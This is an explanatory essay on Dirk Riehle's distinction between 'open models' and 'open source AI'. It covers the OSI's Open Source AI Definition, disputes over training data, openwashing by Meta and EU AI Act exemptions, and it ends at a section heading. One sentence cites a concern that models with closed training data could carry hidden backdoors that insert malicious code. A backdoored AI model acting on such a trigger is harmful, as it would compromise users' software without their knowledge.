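# Dirk Riehle on what should count as genuinely open AI

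## Who Dirk Riehle is and how he defines open source software

Open source software is software whose owner lets everyone use it, change it and pass it on, free of charge. The Linux operating system is a familiar example. The term dates from 1998, and for most of the time since then people have applied it to programs that programmers write by hand. With AI, a company can publish a language model for anyone to download while keeping back the text the model learned from and the code that trained it, and people disagree about whether such a release should be called "open source". The German computer scientist Dirk Riehle thinks it should not. In *Europe’s AI opportunity*, Riehle (2026) calls such releases "open models" and reserves "open source AI" for fuller releases. He has written far more about software than about AI, and his position on AI is easiest to understand by starting with his views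 on software.

Riehle is the professor for open source software at Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nürnberg. He has a doctorate from ETH Zurich and an MBA from Stanford, worked for software firms on both sides of the Atlantic, and led the Open Source Research Group at SAP Labs in Palo Alto before moving to Erlangen in 2009, according to his *Dirk Riehle Half-Page Biography*. Since April 2019 he has edited a column on open source in the IEEE magazine *Computer*. Riehle (2019), in *Open Source Expanded (new column)*, announced that practitioners and other researchers would also write for it. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Why an open source requirement (“public money, public code”) is not enough*, he writes that he advises public agencies as a professor and software vendors as a consultant. His definition of open source is more favorable to vendors than many open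 source enthusiasts would like.

### A definition in one sentence

In *The Future of the Open Source Definition* (2023), Riehle defines free and open source software as software under a licence that gives everyone the right to use it, modify it and pass it on to third parties, "modified or not, all for free". Copyright normally bars everyone but the owner from copying or changing a program. A licence is the owner's permission, which can be limited to one customer, one year and one country, and granted for a fee. An open source licence gives permission to everyone in the world at no charge. Whether a program is open source therefore depends on a decision by its owner, and nobody can tell from the code alone. Riehle writes in *Free and Open Source Software* (2024) that the status is "not an intrinsic property of the software".

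Riehle's one-sentence definition does not mention source code, but he adds immediately afterwards that the ability to modify software implies that its source code is available. He does not explain why, but the reason lies in how programs are written. Programmers write a program as text, in a language such as C or Java, with named variables and explanatory comments. For many languages, a compiler then translates the text into machine code, the long sequences of numbers that a processor executes. Someone who has only the machine code can run the program. But to change how it calculates a tax rate, they would have to find a handful of instructions among millions, without the original names and comments.

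A licence could still permit that change, but the permission would be of very little use. Riehle's inference holds because he moves from a *right* to modify to an *ability* to modify. In his 2024 column, he connected the two by including the right to receive the source code among the rights that every open source licence grants.

He offers the sentence as his own wording of two older texts. One comes from the Free Software Foundation, a US non-profit that the programmer Richard Stallman founded in 1985. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms:

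- Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1 is the freedom to study how the program works and to change it.
- Freedom 2 is the freedom to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3 is the freedom to distribute modified versions.

(The numbering starts at 0 because the foundation had three freedoms around 1990 and later added running the program, which it considered more basic.) Riehle's "use" corresponds to freedom 0, and his "pass on" covers freedoms 2 and 3. His "modify" covers only half of freedom 1, since his sentence leaves out studying the program. The omission is harmless for software because anyone with the source code can read it.

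"All for free" could also mislead. The foundation insists that free software is a matter of liberty. It allows people to charge for copies, but not to make users pay to exercise the freedoms. Riehle's sentence is compatible with that because it is about the rights a licence grants.

The other text is the Open Source Definition (OSD). Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in 1998, and Perens wrote the definition by adapting the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) lists ten criteria, most of which apply to the software's licence. The licence must let people sell or give away the software without a royalty (criterion 1) and make and distribute modified versions (3), although it may require those versions to carry another name (4). To close loopholes, the last four criteria require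 that the rights reach every later recipient automatically and still apply when someone takes the program out of the product it came in, and that the licence not restrict other software on the same disk or depend on any particular technology. The OSI decides which licences to approve by comparing them with this list.

The two organisations have never agreed on philosophy, and the foundation complains that the word "open" never refers to freedom. But it concedes that nearly all open source programs are free software. Riehle treats open source and free software as the same for practical purposes.

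### Source code and restrictions on use

Criteria 2, 5 and 6 raise the hardest questions once the subject is AI. Criterion 2 requires the program to include its source code, or a well-publicised way of getting it for no more than the cost of copying. It defines source code as the "preferred form" for making changes, meaning the version that a programmer would choose to work on. Deliberately scrambled code and intermediate output don't qualify. For example, if a company writes a program in one language and publishes only a tool's translation of it into another, outsiders can read and edit the translation, but the company has not met the criterion, because its own programmers still work in the original.

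So the test depends mainly on what developers do, and the file format is secondary. The Free Software Foundation uses the same test. It writes that a free licence on a binary (a file of machine code) does not make the binary source code, unless the developer always maintains the program by patching that binary and has no real source code for it. This exception almost never arises in ordinary software, but it is close to the centre of the argument about AI models.

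Criteria 5 and 6 forbid a licence to discriminate against any person or group, or against any field of endeavour. The OSI's own examples of forbidden restrictions are bans on business use and on genetic research. Riehle singles out two features of the OSD, one of which is that it does not restrict the use of the software in any way. He writes that plenty of rockets and drones that kill people run Linux, and that this is fine under the definition.

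Some developers object to seeing their own work used for killing. Coraline Ada Ehmke founded the Organization for Ethical Source to define and approve licences that let developers prohibit uses they consider wrong. Free software advocates reply that the user's purpose counts and the developer's does not, since a developer who could veto purposes would still control what users do with their computers. Riehle says ethical licences are by definition not open source, whatever one thinks of their values, because they discriminate against certain uses. Source-available licences are excluded for the same reason, since they let people see the code but typically forbid them to compete with the vendor. A model licence that barred military use, or use by very large companies, would also fail if the existing criteria applied to models.

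### Licence and process

Riehle also stresses that the OSD contains nothing about how people develop the software. Its founders did have a way of working in mind, but they left it out of the ten criteria. Riehle quotes a passage from the OSI's website that praises "distributed peer review and transparency of process". Similarly, the Free Software Foundation's freedom 3 gives people the right to distribute their own modified versions but not the right to take part in someone else's project.

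Riehle therefore sorts software projects into four kinds, by whether the licence is open and whether the process is open. By an open process he means open collaboration, in which everyone can participate, and participants decide on the merits of arguments and set their own rules.

| | Closed process | Open process |
|---|---|---|
| **Open source licence** | Vendor-owned open source: the database MongoDB, before its vendor changed the licence | Community open source: the Apache web server |
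| **Proprietary licence** | Closed source: Adobe Photoshop | Inner source: shared medical-imaging code at Philips |

An open process need not be democratic. Riehle counts both the Apache web server and Linux as community open source, although Apache began with a group of peers who ran the project together and Linux has a "benevolent dictator" in Linus Torvalds.

MongoDB came from a different type of vendor, one that publishes its product under an open source licence to reach customers and also sells it under a commercial licence. To do both, these vendors must hold all the rights, so most of them ask outside contributors to sign theirs over. Developers dislike this and contribute little, so the vendor writes most or all of the code. It also keeps its plans secret from competitors. MongoDB is in the table only as a historical example, because the company had moved to a source-available licence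 by the time Riehle's article appeared, as had Elastic and HashiCorp, the other two vendors he names.

Inner source is the least familiar of the four. Capraro and Riehle (2016), in *Inner Source Definition, Benefits, and Challenges*, define it as the use of open source practices inside an organisation whose software may remain proprietary. Philips builds common components for its medical devices this way, including an implementation of the DICOM standard for medical images. It previously charged its own units a fee to reuse a component. At SAP, where Riehle then worked, more than 400 projects were using the internal platform for such work by June 2007. Photoshop is closed on both counts, although Riehle points out that even it contains open source components.

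The vendor-owned corner of the chart is the disputed one. Critics have called it "faux-pen source" or fraud, and some have asked the OSI to make open governance part of the definition. Riehle reports that these calls did not succeed. He thinks a workable test of open governance would be hard to write, though perhaps not impossible, and he does not expect one. He has also objected to people calling companies with their own open source projects "the new closed source", in a post that the lawyer Kyle Mitchell praised in *Name Calling Isn’t Precise* (2020). That post by Riehle included an earlier version of the chart, with "user innovation" in place of inner source.

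For Riehle, a firm that writes all its code in secret and ignores every suggestion still produces open source software if the licence is right. If the same rule applies to AI, a laboratory could train a model entirely in secret and still release it as open source. This extends his argument beyond software, but it fits how he describes open source AI in 2026, by its components and without any condition on process.

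### The parts of an AI system

Written instructions make up most of a conventional program but only a small part of a modern AI system, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that nobody wrote. Five parts of an AI system matter here.

The *architecture* is the plan of the calculation, which specifies how many layers of arithmetic the system has, how large they are, and how the results of one feed into the next. The *weights* are the numbers that fill in the plan, often many billions of them. Together they make up the model, y = f(x; w), where x is the input, y the output, f the architecture and w the weights. With the same f, the model may write poetry or produce gibberish, depending on w.

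The *training data* is the material from which the model learns its weights. For a language model, this is mainly text. The *training code* is the program that adjusts the weights. It gives the model a passage, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The *inference code* runs when somebody uses the model. It loads the finished weights, feeds in the user's text and calculates the output.

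Of these, the inference code looks most like source code in the everyday sense, but the same code can run many different models. A programmer who studied every line would learn almost nothing about why one of them gives the answers it does. A dispute over Lumo, a chatbot from the company Proton, shows how easily people talk past each other on this point. Proton describes Lumo's code as open source. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI systems are, complained that it could not tell which model Lumo used. Proton answered that Lumo is not a model, that it uses open models, and that its privacy policy lists them. Proton's claim about the code may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the models are open.

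The training code and training data are more like source code. Training turns them into weights roughly as a compiler turns source code into machine code, and a developer who wants a fundamentally different model goes back to them. But the comparison is loose. Compiling a program is usually cheap, and anyone with the right tools can repeat it. Training a large model is very expensive, and a second run will not normally give the same weights because the process involves chance. The data is also unusual as source code, because the people who wrote it mostly did so for other purposes and often still own it.

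That leaves the weights, which look like machine code. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a program, but people do modify them. The software company Red Hat observes that most improvements to AI models in the open source community involve changing the weights or fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on new examples), without access to the original training data. If the preferred form is whatever people change in practice, the weights qualify. The Free Software Foundation's exception for patched binaries seems to support the same conclusion, except that its second condition requires the developer to have no real source code, and a laboratory that trained its own model still has the data and the training code, or at least had them.

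What someone needs depends on what they want to do with a model. The weights and some examples are enough to make it write in a friendlier tone, but finding out what it learned from takes more. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that the root problem with Chinese open models is closed training data, because without it nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would put backdoors in the code it writes. In *Make AI models open source, but do it right!*, the computer scientist Holger Voormann accordingly asks developers to publish both the data and the code.

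In software, the same files let people read a program and change it, so Riehle could leave source code out of his definition and treat it as implied. In an AI system, reading and changing require different components. Riehle did not choose between these components in his 2023 article, which deals only with software, or when he turned to AI in 2026. In 2026 he asked for all the components that people need to read, modify, run and distribute the work, but did not list them.

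## From software to AI: open models and open source AI

In a blog post published on 24 February 2026, Riehle disputes an *MIT Technology Review* article's claim that Chinese companies were embracing open source AI with their government's backing. He says they typically release only open models, whereas true open source AI includes "all components". Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on China's AI companies, likewise describes their releases as open-weight.

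Most of the post is about what Europe should do. Riehle worries that foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products) reflect a worldview that comes from their training data and from the governments with power over their makers. He mentions Chinese models whose output denies any knowledge of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. He also imagines a health AI that gives Western patients poor advice because it was trained mainly on data about people of Chinese descent. Riehle later changed the post's subtitle from "Countering Digital Cultural Colonialism" to "Unbiased foundation models" and made small edits elsewhere, but he did not change the passages on openness.

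### From rights to components

Riehle distinguishes open models from open source AI in only a few sentences. Most of the argument for the distinction is in his writing on software, where he holds that the right to modify comes with the material needed to do so. If modifying an AI system requires more than its weights, a company that publishes only the weights has not released open source AI, however permissive its licence.

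Whether a model meets that condition depends on what "all components" covers. Including training code along with the weights is easy to accept, but including training data is disputed. Riehle never says outright that developers must publish their data, though his wording suggests it. He includes the verb "read", which was absent from his 2023 definition of open source software, and nobody can read weights. He also writes that a consortium building open source AI "can only use open data". There would be little reason for this restriction if the consortium had to publish only its weights and code, because it could then train on text it had no right to republish.

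Riehle's remark about open data may only mean that a consortium could not acquire people's facial, identity and health data, since he contrasts the consortium with companies that buy it. The more natural reading is that he wants the data released, but that is still an inference.

### What weights allow

People who have only a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, paying only for equipment and electricity, or choose a company to host it. They can also fine-tune it on their own data while keeping control of that data. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) acknowledges these benefits but says users still cannot fully study or modify such a model.

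Suppose a hospital uses an open model and learns that a fraudulent drug trial was among the training texts. It wants a model that never learned from the trial. In its simplest form, each step of training changes the weights by this rule:

w_new = w_old − η · g(w_old, x)

Here x is the text the model is currently learning from, g measures how the error on that text changes as each weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The finished weights are the starting weights minus the sum of all these adjustments. So it might seem that the hospital could calculate the adjustments from the fraudulent trial and add them back.

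But g depends on w_old as well as on x, so once the model had learned from the trial, every later adjustment came out slightly differently. The only sure way to get a model free of the trial's influence is to run the training again without it, which requires the training code and the rest of the data. With the weights alone, the hospital could fine-tune the model to stop recommending the drug, but it couldn't be certain that no other effect remained.

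Access to the data also helps people who never retrain a large model, since few could afford to. They can search the data to see what the model learned from. Researchers studying OLMo, a language model from the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), inserted new information into the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. The Open Source Initiative reports that they relied on the full dataset and on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

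Riehle's argument for opening "all components" rather than just the weights therefore holds if the right to modify means being able to make any change the original developer could make. If being able to make useful changes is enough, the weights alone already allow many of them. Riehle wants people to be able to "fully" read and modify the work, which suggests the stricter standard, also the usual one in software.

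### How the OSI treats training data

The OSI also decided that weights are not enough. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, it brought together more than 100 participants from 27 countries to write the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which its board approved in October 2024. The definition adapts the four software freedoms to AI. In version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative lists what a developer must provide to make these freedoms real:

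- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under terms that the OSI approves.
- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data.
- **Data information:** a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

These requirements apply even to releases described as "open source weights", so a release of weights under a free licence, and nothing else, does not qualify for that phrase.

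Data information takes the place of the full dataset. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

| Class of data | Who can get it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
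| Open | Anyone, with the right to change it and pass it on | Share it |
| Public | Anyone, for as long as it stays available | Give full details of where to get it |
| Obtainable | Anyone who gets it from a third party, perhaps for a fee | Give full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Only the developer, as with private medical records | Describe it in detail |

The duty to share open data appears in these answers but not in the definition, which requires only descriptions and lists of sources, so a developer could comply with its text without publishing any data. Yet Stefano Maffulli, executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), wrote in November 2024 that a system must release "all the data that one can legally share". In September 2026 the OSI described the requirement differently again, as either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it.

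The OSI chose not to require developers to publish all their training data, mainly for legal reasons. Felix Reda explains the copyright problem in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. Reda is a former member of the European Parliament who now works on policy at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Software developers normally own their code or have a licence to pass it on, but AI developers train largely on other people's work. EU law lets them copy that work for training, unless (outside scientific research) its owner has opted out, but doesn't let them republish it. A company could therefore lawfully train on a web page marked "all rights reserved" but break the law by publishing the dataset that contains it. If the OSAID required publication, only proprietary developers could use the copyright exception.

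A dataset on the internet has to be legal in every country where people can download it, which causes problems even with old works. The first version of Mickey Mouse is in the public domain in the US, but Reda says German copyright still protects it because of a treaty from 1892.

The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written during the drafting of the OSAID, describes a case in which this mattered. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on The Pile, a public dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. The dataset appears to be legal to share in Japan. Under a strict data requirement, it would be unclear whether Pythia was open source only in Japan or had stopped being open source when the dataset went offline.

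Privacy also prevents some developers from publishing their training data, such as the patient records used to train a system that recognises bone cancer. The Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums* proposes publishing the code, exact instructions and an anonymised sample, so that others can train a version on their own X-rays. In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model without pooling their records, so there is no combined dataset to publish.

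### Is the data source code?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called the OSI's definition "terrible". He wrote that a neural network's training data is its source code, because developers use it to program the model. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, told The New Stack for *The Case Against OSI’s Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that his definition could be applied to AI and that the OSI should have published a procedure for doing so. Perens thinks his definition could also cover the training data.

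The Open Source Initiative (OSI) denies that training data is source code. It says practitioners do not necessarily use the data to modify a trained model, and that its volunteers rated the training and data-processing code as more important. But the first argument leaves out the changes that people make by training a model again. A critic on the OSI's forum, in the thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, replied that practitioners constantly select, filter and deduplicate data before they "compile" it into a model. The critic argued that the data must be part of the preferred form because many modifications are possible only through it. The hospital with the fraudulent drug trial needs to make such a modification, and the OSI's answer doesn't help it unless it can obtain the rest of the data.

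The OSI has also compared unshareable data to the proprietary system libraries that many open source programs need. Emacs, a text editor, is open source even on a Mac, where it depends on Apple's closed code. The comparison is weak because training data shapes the model itself, while Apple's libraries are separate from Emacs, so anyone with the Emacs source code can change every part of the program.

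The legal arguments are stronger, but they show only that a data requirement would exclude many useful systems, not whether the data is source code. If a software company cannot legally publish some of its source code, nobody would call the rest of the program plus a description of the missing part open source. However, the company can usually rewrite the missing part, which an AI developer can't do with data such as other people's medical records.

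Bradley Kühn, who writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit, is less certain than Schneier about where the line should be. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), he complains that the OSAID does not ensure that the public can reproduce a system. He believes that freely licensed public data is the ideal, but says he does not yet know whether it is the only acceptable option, and expects a good answer to take at least a decade. He wanted the OSI to publish recommendations instead of a definition. Schneier concedes that the OSI has a point about medical data, and suggests calling such systems "open weights".

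The February 2026 post is the only one on Riehle's website tagged "Open Source AI", and he doesn't mention the OSAID in it. His four verbs closely match the OSI's four freedoms, and neither he nor the OSI considers weights alone enough. He seems stricter about data. The OSI refused to limit open source AI to open data because that would confine it to a tiny niche. Riehle accepts that his consortium would "already be at a disadvantage" to companies such as Anthropic and Google, and plans around it.

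The Open Source Initiative may still revise its position. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

### Riehle's plan for a European consortium

Riehle also has commercial reasons to care about the difference between open models and open source AI. He calls open source software a "strategic weapon". A free alternative limits what the market leader can charge, its lower costs let a vendor reach more customers, and an ecosystem of other products can grow around it. He thinks this strategy will not work with open models, because they won't attract the "(commercial) community" needed to continue the work.

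The success of Chinese open models is evidence against at least part of this. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, making Qwen the largest such ecosystem there. It also describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption.

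Riehle could reply that making a derivative of Qwen is different from helping to build the next Qwen. Competing companies write Linux together, and the number of Qwen derivatives isn't evidence of similar collaboration. The distinction is fair, but it narrows his claim, because open models can clearly create an ecosystem even if outsiders don't share in the core development. Publishing every component wouldn't guarantee that outsiders shared in it either, since by Riehle's own account vendor-owned open source software attracts few outside contributions.

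Riehle proposes that European companies develop open source foundation models together. They might earn nothing from the models directly, but they could reduce what American and Chinese companies earn from theirs. He compares this to Intel's use of Linux against Windows. Intel sells processors, and customers who pay less for an operating system have more to spend on hardware. Riehle says such a strategy shifts revenue to "adjacent layers and components". He doesn't list these for AI, but they could include hosting, specialised applications and consulting.

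Riehle also expects a benefit from keeping the work in one region, because engineers would tend to stay in Europe and take their knowledge with them when they changed employers. He does not want the EU to pay for any of this, because he thinks subsidies would attract people interested in the money rather than results. Sebastian Raible, who represents open source businesses, takes a different view. In *Open source* (2025), he called OpenEuroLLM, a model project that the European Commission launched, "a good start".

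Riehle would instead have the EU regulate AI products, perhaps by requiring them to pass a test for political bias that uses Wikipedia as its standard. Such a test would examine a model's answers, so it would work on closed models too. Open training data would also let people look for the cause of a bias. This is a good argument for openness, but Riehle does not make it.

Riehle says the consortium's licence "must be a permissive one" rather than a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. The OSAID allows both. He prefers permissive terms because relying on open data is a handicap. These terms would let a member train the shared model further on private data that the consortium could not use and sell the result as a proprietary product. Riehle accepts such extensions, "reprehensible or not".

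The extended model would no longer be open source AI by Riehle's own test, since buyers would not get all the components, but the shared model would still qualify. The plan is consistent, because companies can also build closed software products on permissively licensed code. However, many Europeans might end up using closed models with private training data, and would have to trust the companies that extended them.

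### Three releases

Meta's Llama 2 fails Riehle's test for two reasons. Its licence does not give everyone the same rights, because companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must ask Meta for permission to use it. Meta also did not release the training data. While drafting the OSAID, the Open Source Initiative concluded that Llama would fail that definition even with an acceptable licence, because Meta did not provide data information.

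Qwen is a closer case, because Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That licence became close to the default for Chinese open models after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. People may use, change and sell these Qwen models freely, but they can't inspect or rebuild the training data, so for Riehle they are open models rather than open source AI. With BLOOM, a model from the research project BigScience, the problem was the legal terms instead. The Open Source Initiative examined it and thought it would probably pass if those terms were different.

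OLMo comes closest to "all components". Ai2 publishes its weights, code, checkpoints and training data, and it passed when OSI volunteers tried out the OSAID on existing models, though the OSI says these results are not certifications. It is less clear whether OLMo meets Riehle's condition of open data. Ai2 first released Dolma, OLMo's training dataset, under a restrictive licence and later switched to a permissive one. But Ai2 did not write most of the texts in Dolma, and the OSI saw the same legal uncertainty there as with The Pile. If a court ruled that Ai2 had no right to share some of those texts, OLMo could fail a strict version of Riehle's test and still satisfy the OSI's.

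## What openwashing means to Riehle and what it means for AI

Openwashing means claiming the good name of openness without being open. The accusation only makes sense if that name has value, and Riehle thinks it has a lot. In his 2023 column, he writes that open source has become a household name with a "sterling reputation", and that governments increasingly ask for it when they buy software. Every program under an OSI-approved licence benefits from this reputation, whoever wrote it. Many organisations have drafted licences for their own purposes and failed to get them approved.

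Vendors need the goodwill most when a product is new. Potential customers can download an open source program and try it without negotiating a contract, which gives the vendor initial access to them. Once the product has matured, the vendor needs goodwill less, and its investors want higher profits. Riehle considers a switch to a source-available licence "a foregone conclusion" at that stage.

### The post of December 2024

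In *What is “openwashing” (in software)?*, a post from 7 December 2024, Riehle describes openwashing as a charge that supporters of community open source make against commercial open source companies. He says these supporters want to shame the companies into changing their business model and deter others from adopting it. They accept that the companies may be providing open source software, but they complain that community projects built the goodwill attached to the term “open source” and that a vendor working in private misleads users by drawing on it.

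This charge relies on a narrower definition, under which software counts as open source only if a community develops and owns it. Riehle answers that the accepted definition treats open source software "as an artifact only", meaning the program people receive and the rights that come with it. It follows, though he doesn't say so, that a vendor can truthfully call its openly licensed program open source.

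A vendor can truthfully call its database open source and still mislead users, who may expect a community that would keep it going if the vendor lost interest. Riehle rejected a similar complaint in 2023, that vendors erode trust in open source by changing their licences. He argued that the warning signs had always been visible in how these vendors work, and that users should therefore think before they depend on such software, because "payday will come, sooner or later". That is reasonable advice for a company with its own lawyers and engineers, but a small charity is less likely to know what the signs mean.

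Riehle says that, in the short term, successful shaming benefits open source enthusiasts, who get to assert their moral convictions, and large cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which get free software. The cloud providers sell access to vendors' open source products as a service, competing with the vendors. A source-available licence would stop them, so they benefit if vendors feel obliged to keep releasing new versions under an open source licence.

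Riehle thinks everybody loses in the long term if shaming makes the strategy of commercial open source companies unattractive. These companies typically need venture capital to get started, and he expects that investors would finance software companies in other ways, leaving less innovative open source software. He gives no figures for this and names no company that changed its plans because of the criticism. He also expects successful vendors to abandon open source eventually, which limits the public's loss mainly to the early versions of their products. Those versions are still valuable, because people can go on using and developing them under the original licence.

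### Closed development and missing rights

The post is about software and does not mention AI, where critics usually mean something different by openwashing. The complaint about a vendor's open source database is that users have little say in its development, though they get all the rights and source code. The complaint about AI companies is that users don't get the rights or components that the name implies. Riehle can reject the first complaint because the definition of open source covers only the artifact, but that answer doesn't work against the second, which is about the artifact.

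The dispute over Meta's Llama models shows the difference. In July 2023, Meta introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source LLM" (large language model). The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) accused Meta of "open source washing" a proprietary model. The article quoted Erica Brescia, a venture capitalist at Redpoint, who asked how Meta and its partner Microsoft could justify calling the model open source when its licence was not OSI-approved and did not comply with the OSD.

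In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed wider access to powerful AI but asked Meta to correct its claim that LLaMa is open source. It said Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

Meta kept using the term, launching Llama 3 in April 2024 as a "state-of-the-art open source large language model". DataEthics.eu quotes that statement and calls Llama a perfect example of openwashing. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative found that the Llama 3 licences fail on the freedom to use the model for any purpose and on the OSD's two criteria against discrimination. It added that the newer licences exclude people in the European Union. A commenter in the Initiative's forum thread about the piece later complained that the Llama 4 licence also excludes Europeans, in this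 case from its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

These objections are about what people receive and what they may do with it, not about Meta turning away outside contributors. DataEthics.eu comes closest to objecting to the process, because it wants companies to document publicly how they develop and train their models. But a company can publish this documentation without letting anyone else take part. The documentation also matters more for a model than for a program, because anyone who wants to retrain the model needs it, so it can be part of the artifact.

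Riehle's defence of commercial vendors therefore does not cover Meta. Under his definition, an open source licence gives its rights to everyone, and Llama's licence does not. This is an inference, since he doesn't discuss Llama in the 2024 post or his 2023 column.

Riehle's February 2026 complaint about the phrase "open source AI" fits the inference. He objected that the Chinese releases were missing components, and didn't ask whether outsiders could join the development. But he did not use the word "openwashing" or accuse the Chinese companies of mislabelling their work.

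Llama is a fairly easy case because its licence restricts who may use it. It is harder to say whether a company is openwashing if it releases weights under a proper open source licence and keeps everything else secret. *Rethinking open source generative AI*, a 2024 paper on openwashing and EU law, says it is. However, that depends on which components a company must release to call a model open source, and critics disagree. Tech Policy Press' *Open washing is everywhere in AI. Four criteria cut through it* demands the architecture, training code, weights and training data, whereas the OSI accepts a detailed description of the data. A company can also avoid the term "open source". heise's *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition* points out that Google calls its Gemma models "open" rather than "open source".

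### Who is diluting the brand?

Loose use of the term "open source" can harm people who don't use Llama. A small firm that wants to build a product on an open source program can now check that the licence is on the OSI's list and start work. If "open source" also came to cover licences that exclude Europeans or very large companies, the firm would have to study the terms of every release. Developers who did grant all the rights would benefit less from calling their work open source.

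Bruce Perens told The New Stack that the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) "dilutes the Open Source brand". Now that AI has a separate definition, he expects somebody to write a commercial one that leaves out the rights companies find troublesome, and he fears there could eventually be one definition per company. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also worries about the name, but it blames Meta, which it accuses of trying to redefine open source for its own benefit.

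Amanda Brock, who heads the non-profit OpenUK, offered some support for Perens's prediction. She told FOSS Force in September 2025 that she had seen a Meta-sponsored report with its own made-up definitions of open source AI and open source software. She said this would not be happening without the OSAID.

The dates count against her explanation. Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, more than a year before the OSI approved the OSAID. The OSI makes the same point and says that critics who mix up the two issues are helping Meta. A second definition could still have encouraged more misuse of the term.

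Riehle has defended the name too, but against vendors who wanted the OSD to include source-available licences. He wrote in 2023 that he was "very happy" to see the OSI refuse. That view was about software licences and doesn't make him a critic of the OSAID.

Supporters of the OSAID can reply that a published definition protects the name, because anyone can check a model against it and point out that the model fails. When the OSI released the definition, heise reported that it excluded Llama and that Aleph Alpha and Stability AI, which also called their models open source, would at least have to check theirs.

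But Llama is a poor example of what the OSAID adds. As the OSI says, the new definition isn't needed to show that Llama's licence fails the old one. The OSAID makes more difference for models such as Alibaba's Qwen, many of which have an approved licence. The dispute over those models is whether weights alone are enough, and the OSAID settles it, at least for those who accept the definition.

Many companies do not follow the OSI's definition of open source AI. The OSI can criticise them publicly but cannot penalise them. Perens told FOSS Force that most AI vendors had not recognised the OSI's authority, and called Meta "the most glaring example". He said the definition was supposed to reduce openwashing, but that openwashing was still the problem a year later. That is a fair criticism of the results so far, though we don't know how many companies would have misused the term without the definition.

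### What EU law offers open source models

Companies that sell AI in the European Union also have a legal reason to want their models to count as open source. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. It lifts some of them for open source releases, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains:

| Duty of the provider | Does it apply to open source models? |
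|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

These exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The largest developers therefore gain little from the exemptions, at least for their best models.

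To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open source licence and publish its weights, together with information on its architecture and use. The relevant part of the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, does not require providers to publish training code or training data. A small model with an Apache licence and secret training data could therefore count as open source under the exemption, while Riehle would call it only an open model. Providers of exempt models still have duties on training data and copyright because, as the European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an open source release may reveal little about the data or about compliance with copyright.

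The guidelines are stricter about licences. A licence cannot ban commercial use or impose extra licensing requirements on services above a certain number of users, so a provider using a clause like the one in Llama's licence would lose the exemption. The provider also cannot charge for access to the model, although it can sell optional support. But the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. The OSD has no such exception, so a licence could satisfy the Commission and still not be open source by the OSI's standard or Riehle's.

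A company does not qualify for these exemptions by advertising something as "open source", because they depend on the licence and on what the company has published. Companies therefore have an incentive to argue for a generous reading of the term. The guidelines leave some room for that, since they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

The exemptions remain in force in late 2026. A law that took effect in July 2026 changed many other parts of the Act but not the articles that contain the exemptions, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose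 AI models*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In 2024, heise asked whether EU policy would adapt to the OSI's new definition. So far, the conditions for the exemption do not include the training code or the detailed data information that the OSI requires.

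## One strict definition or several labels

Riehle has not written a full definition of open source AI, but his 2023 column explains what he admires about the Open Source Definition (OSD). His reasons are relevant to AI, where people now disagree about whether to have one strict definition, as in software, or several labels for different amounts of openness.

### How reviewers use the definition

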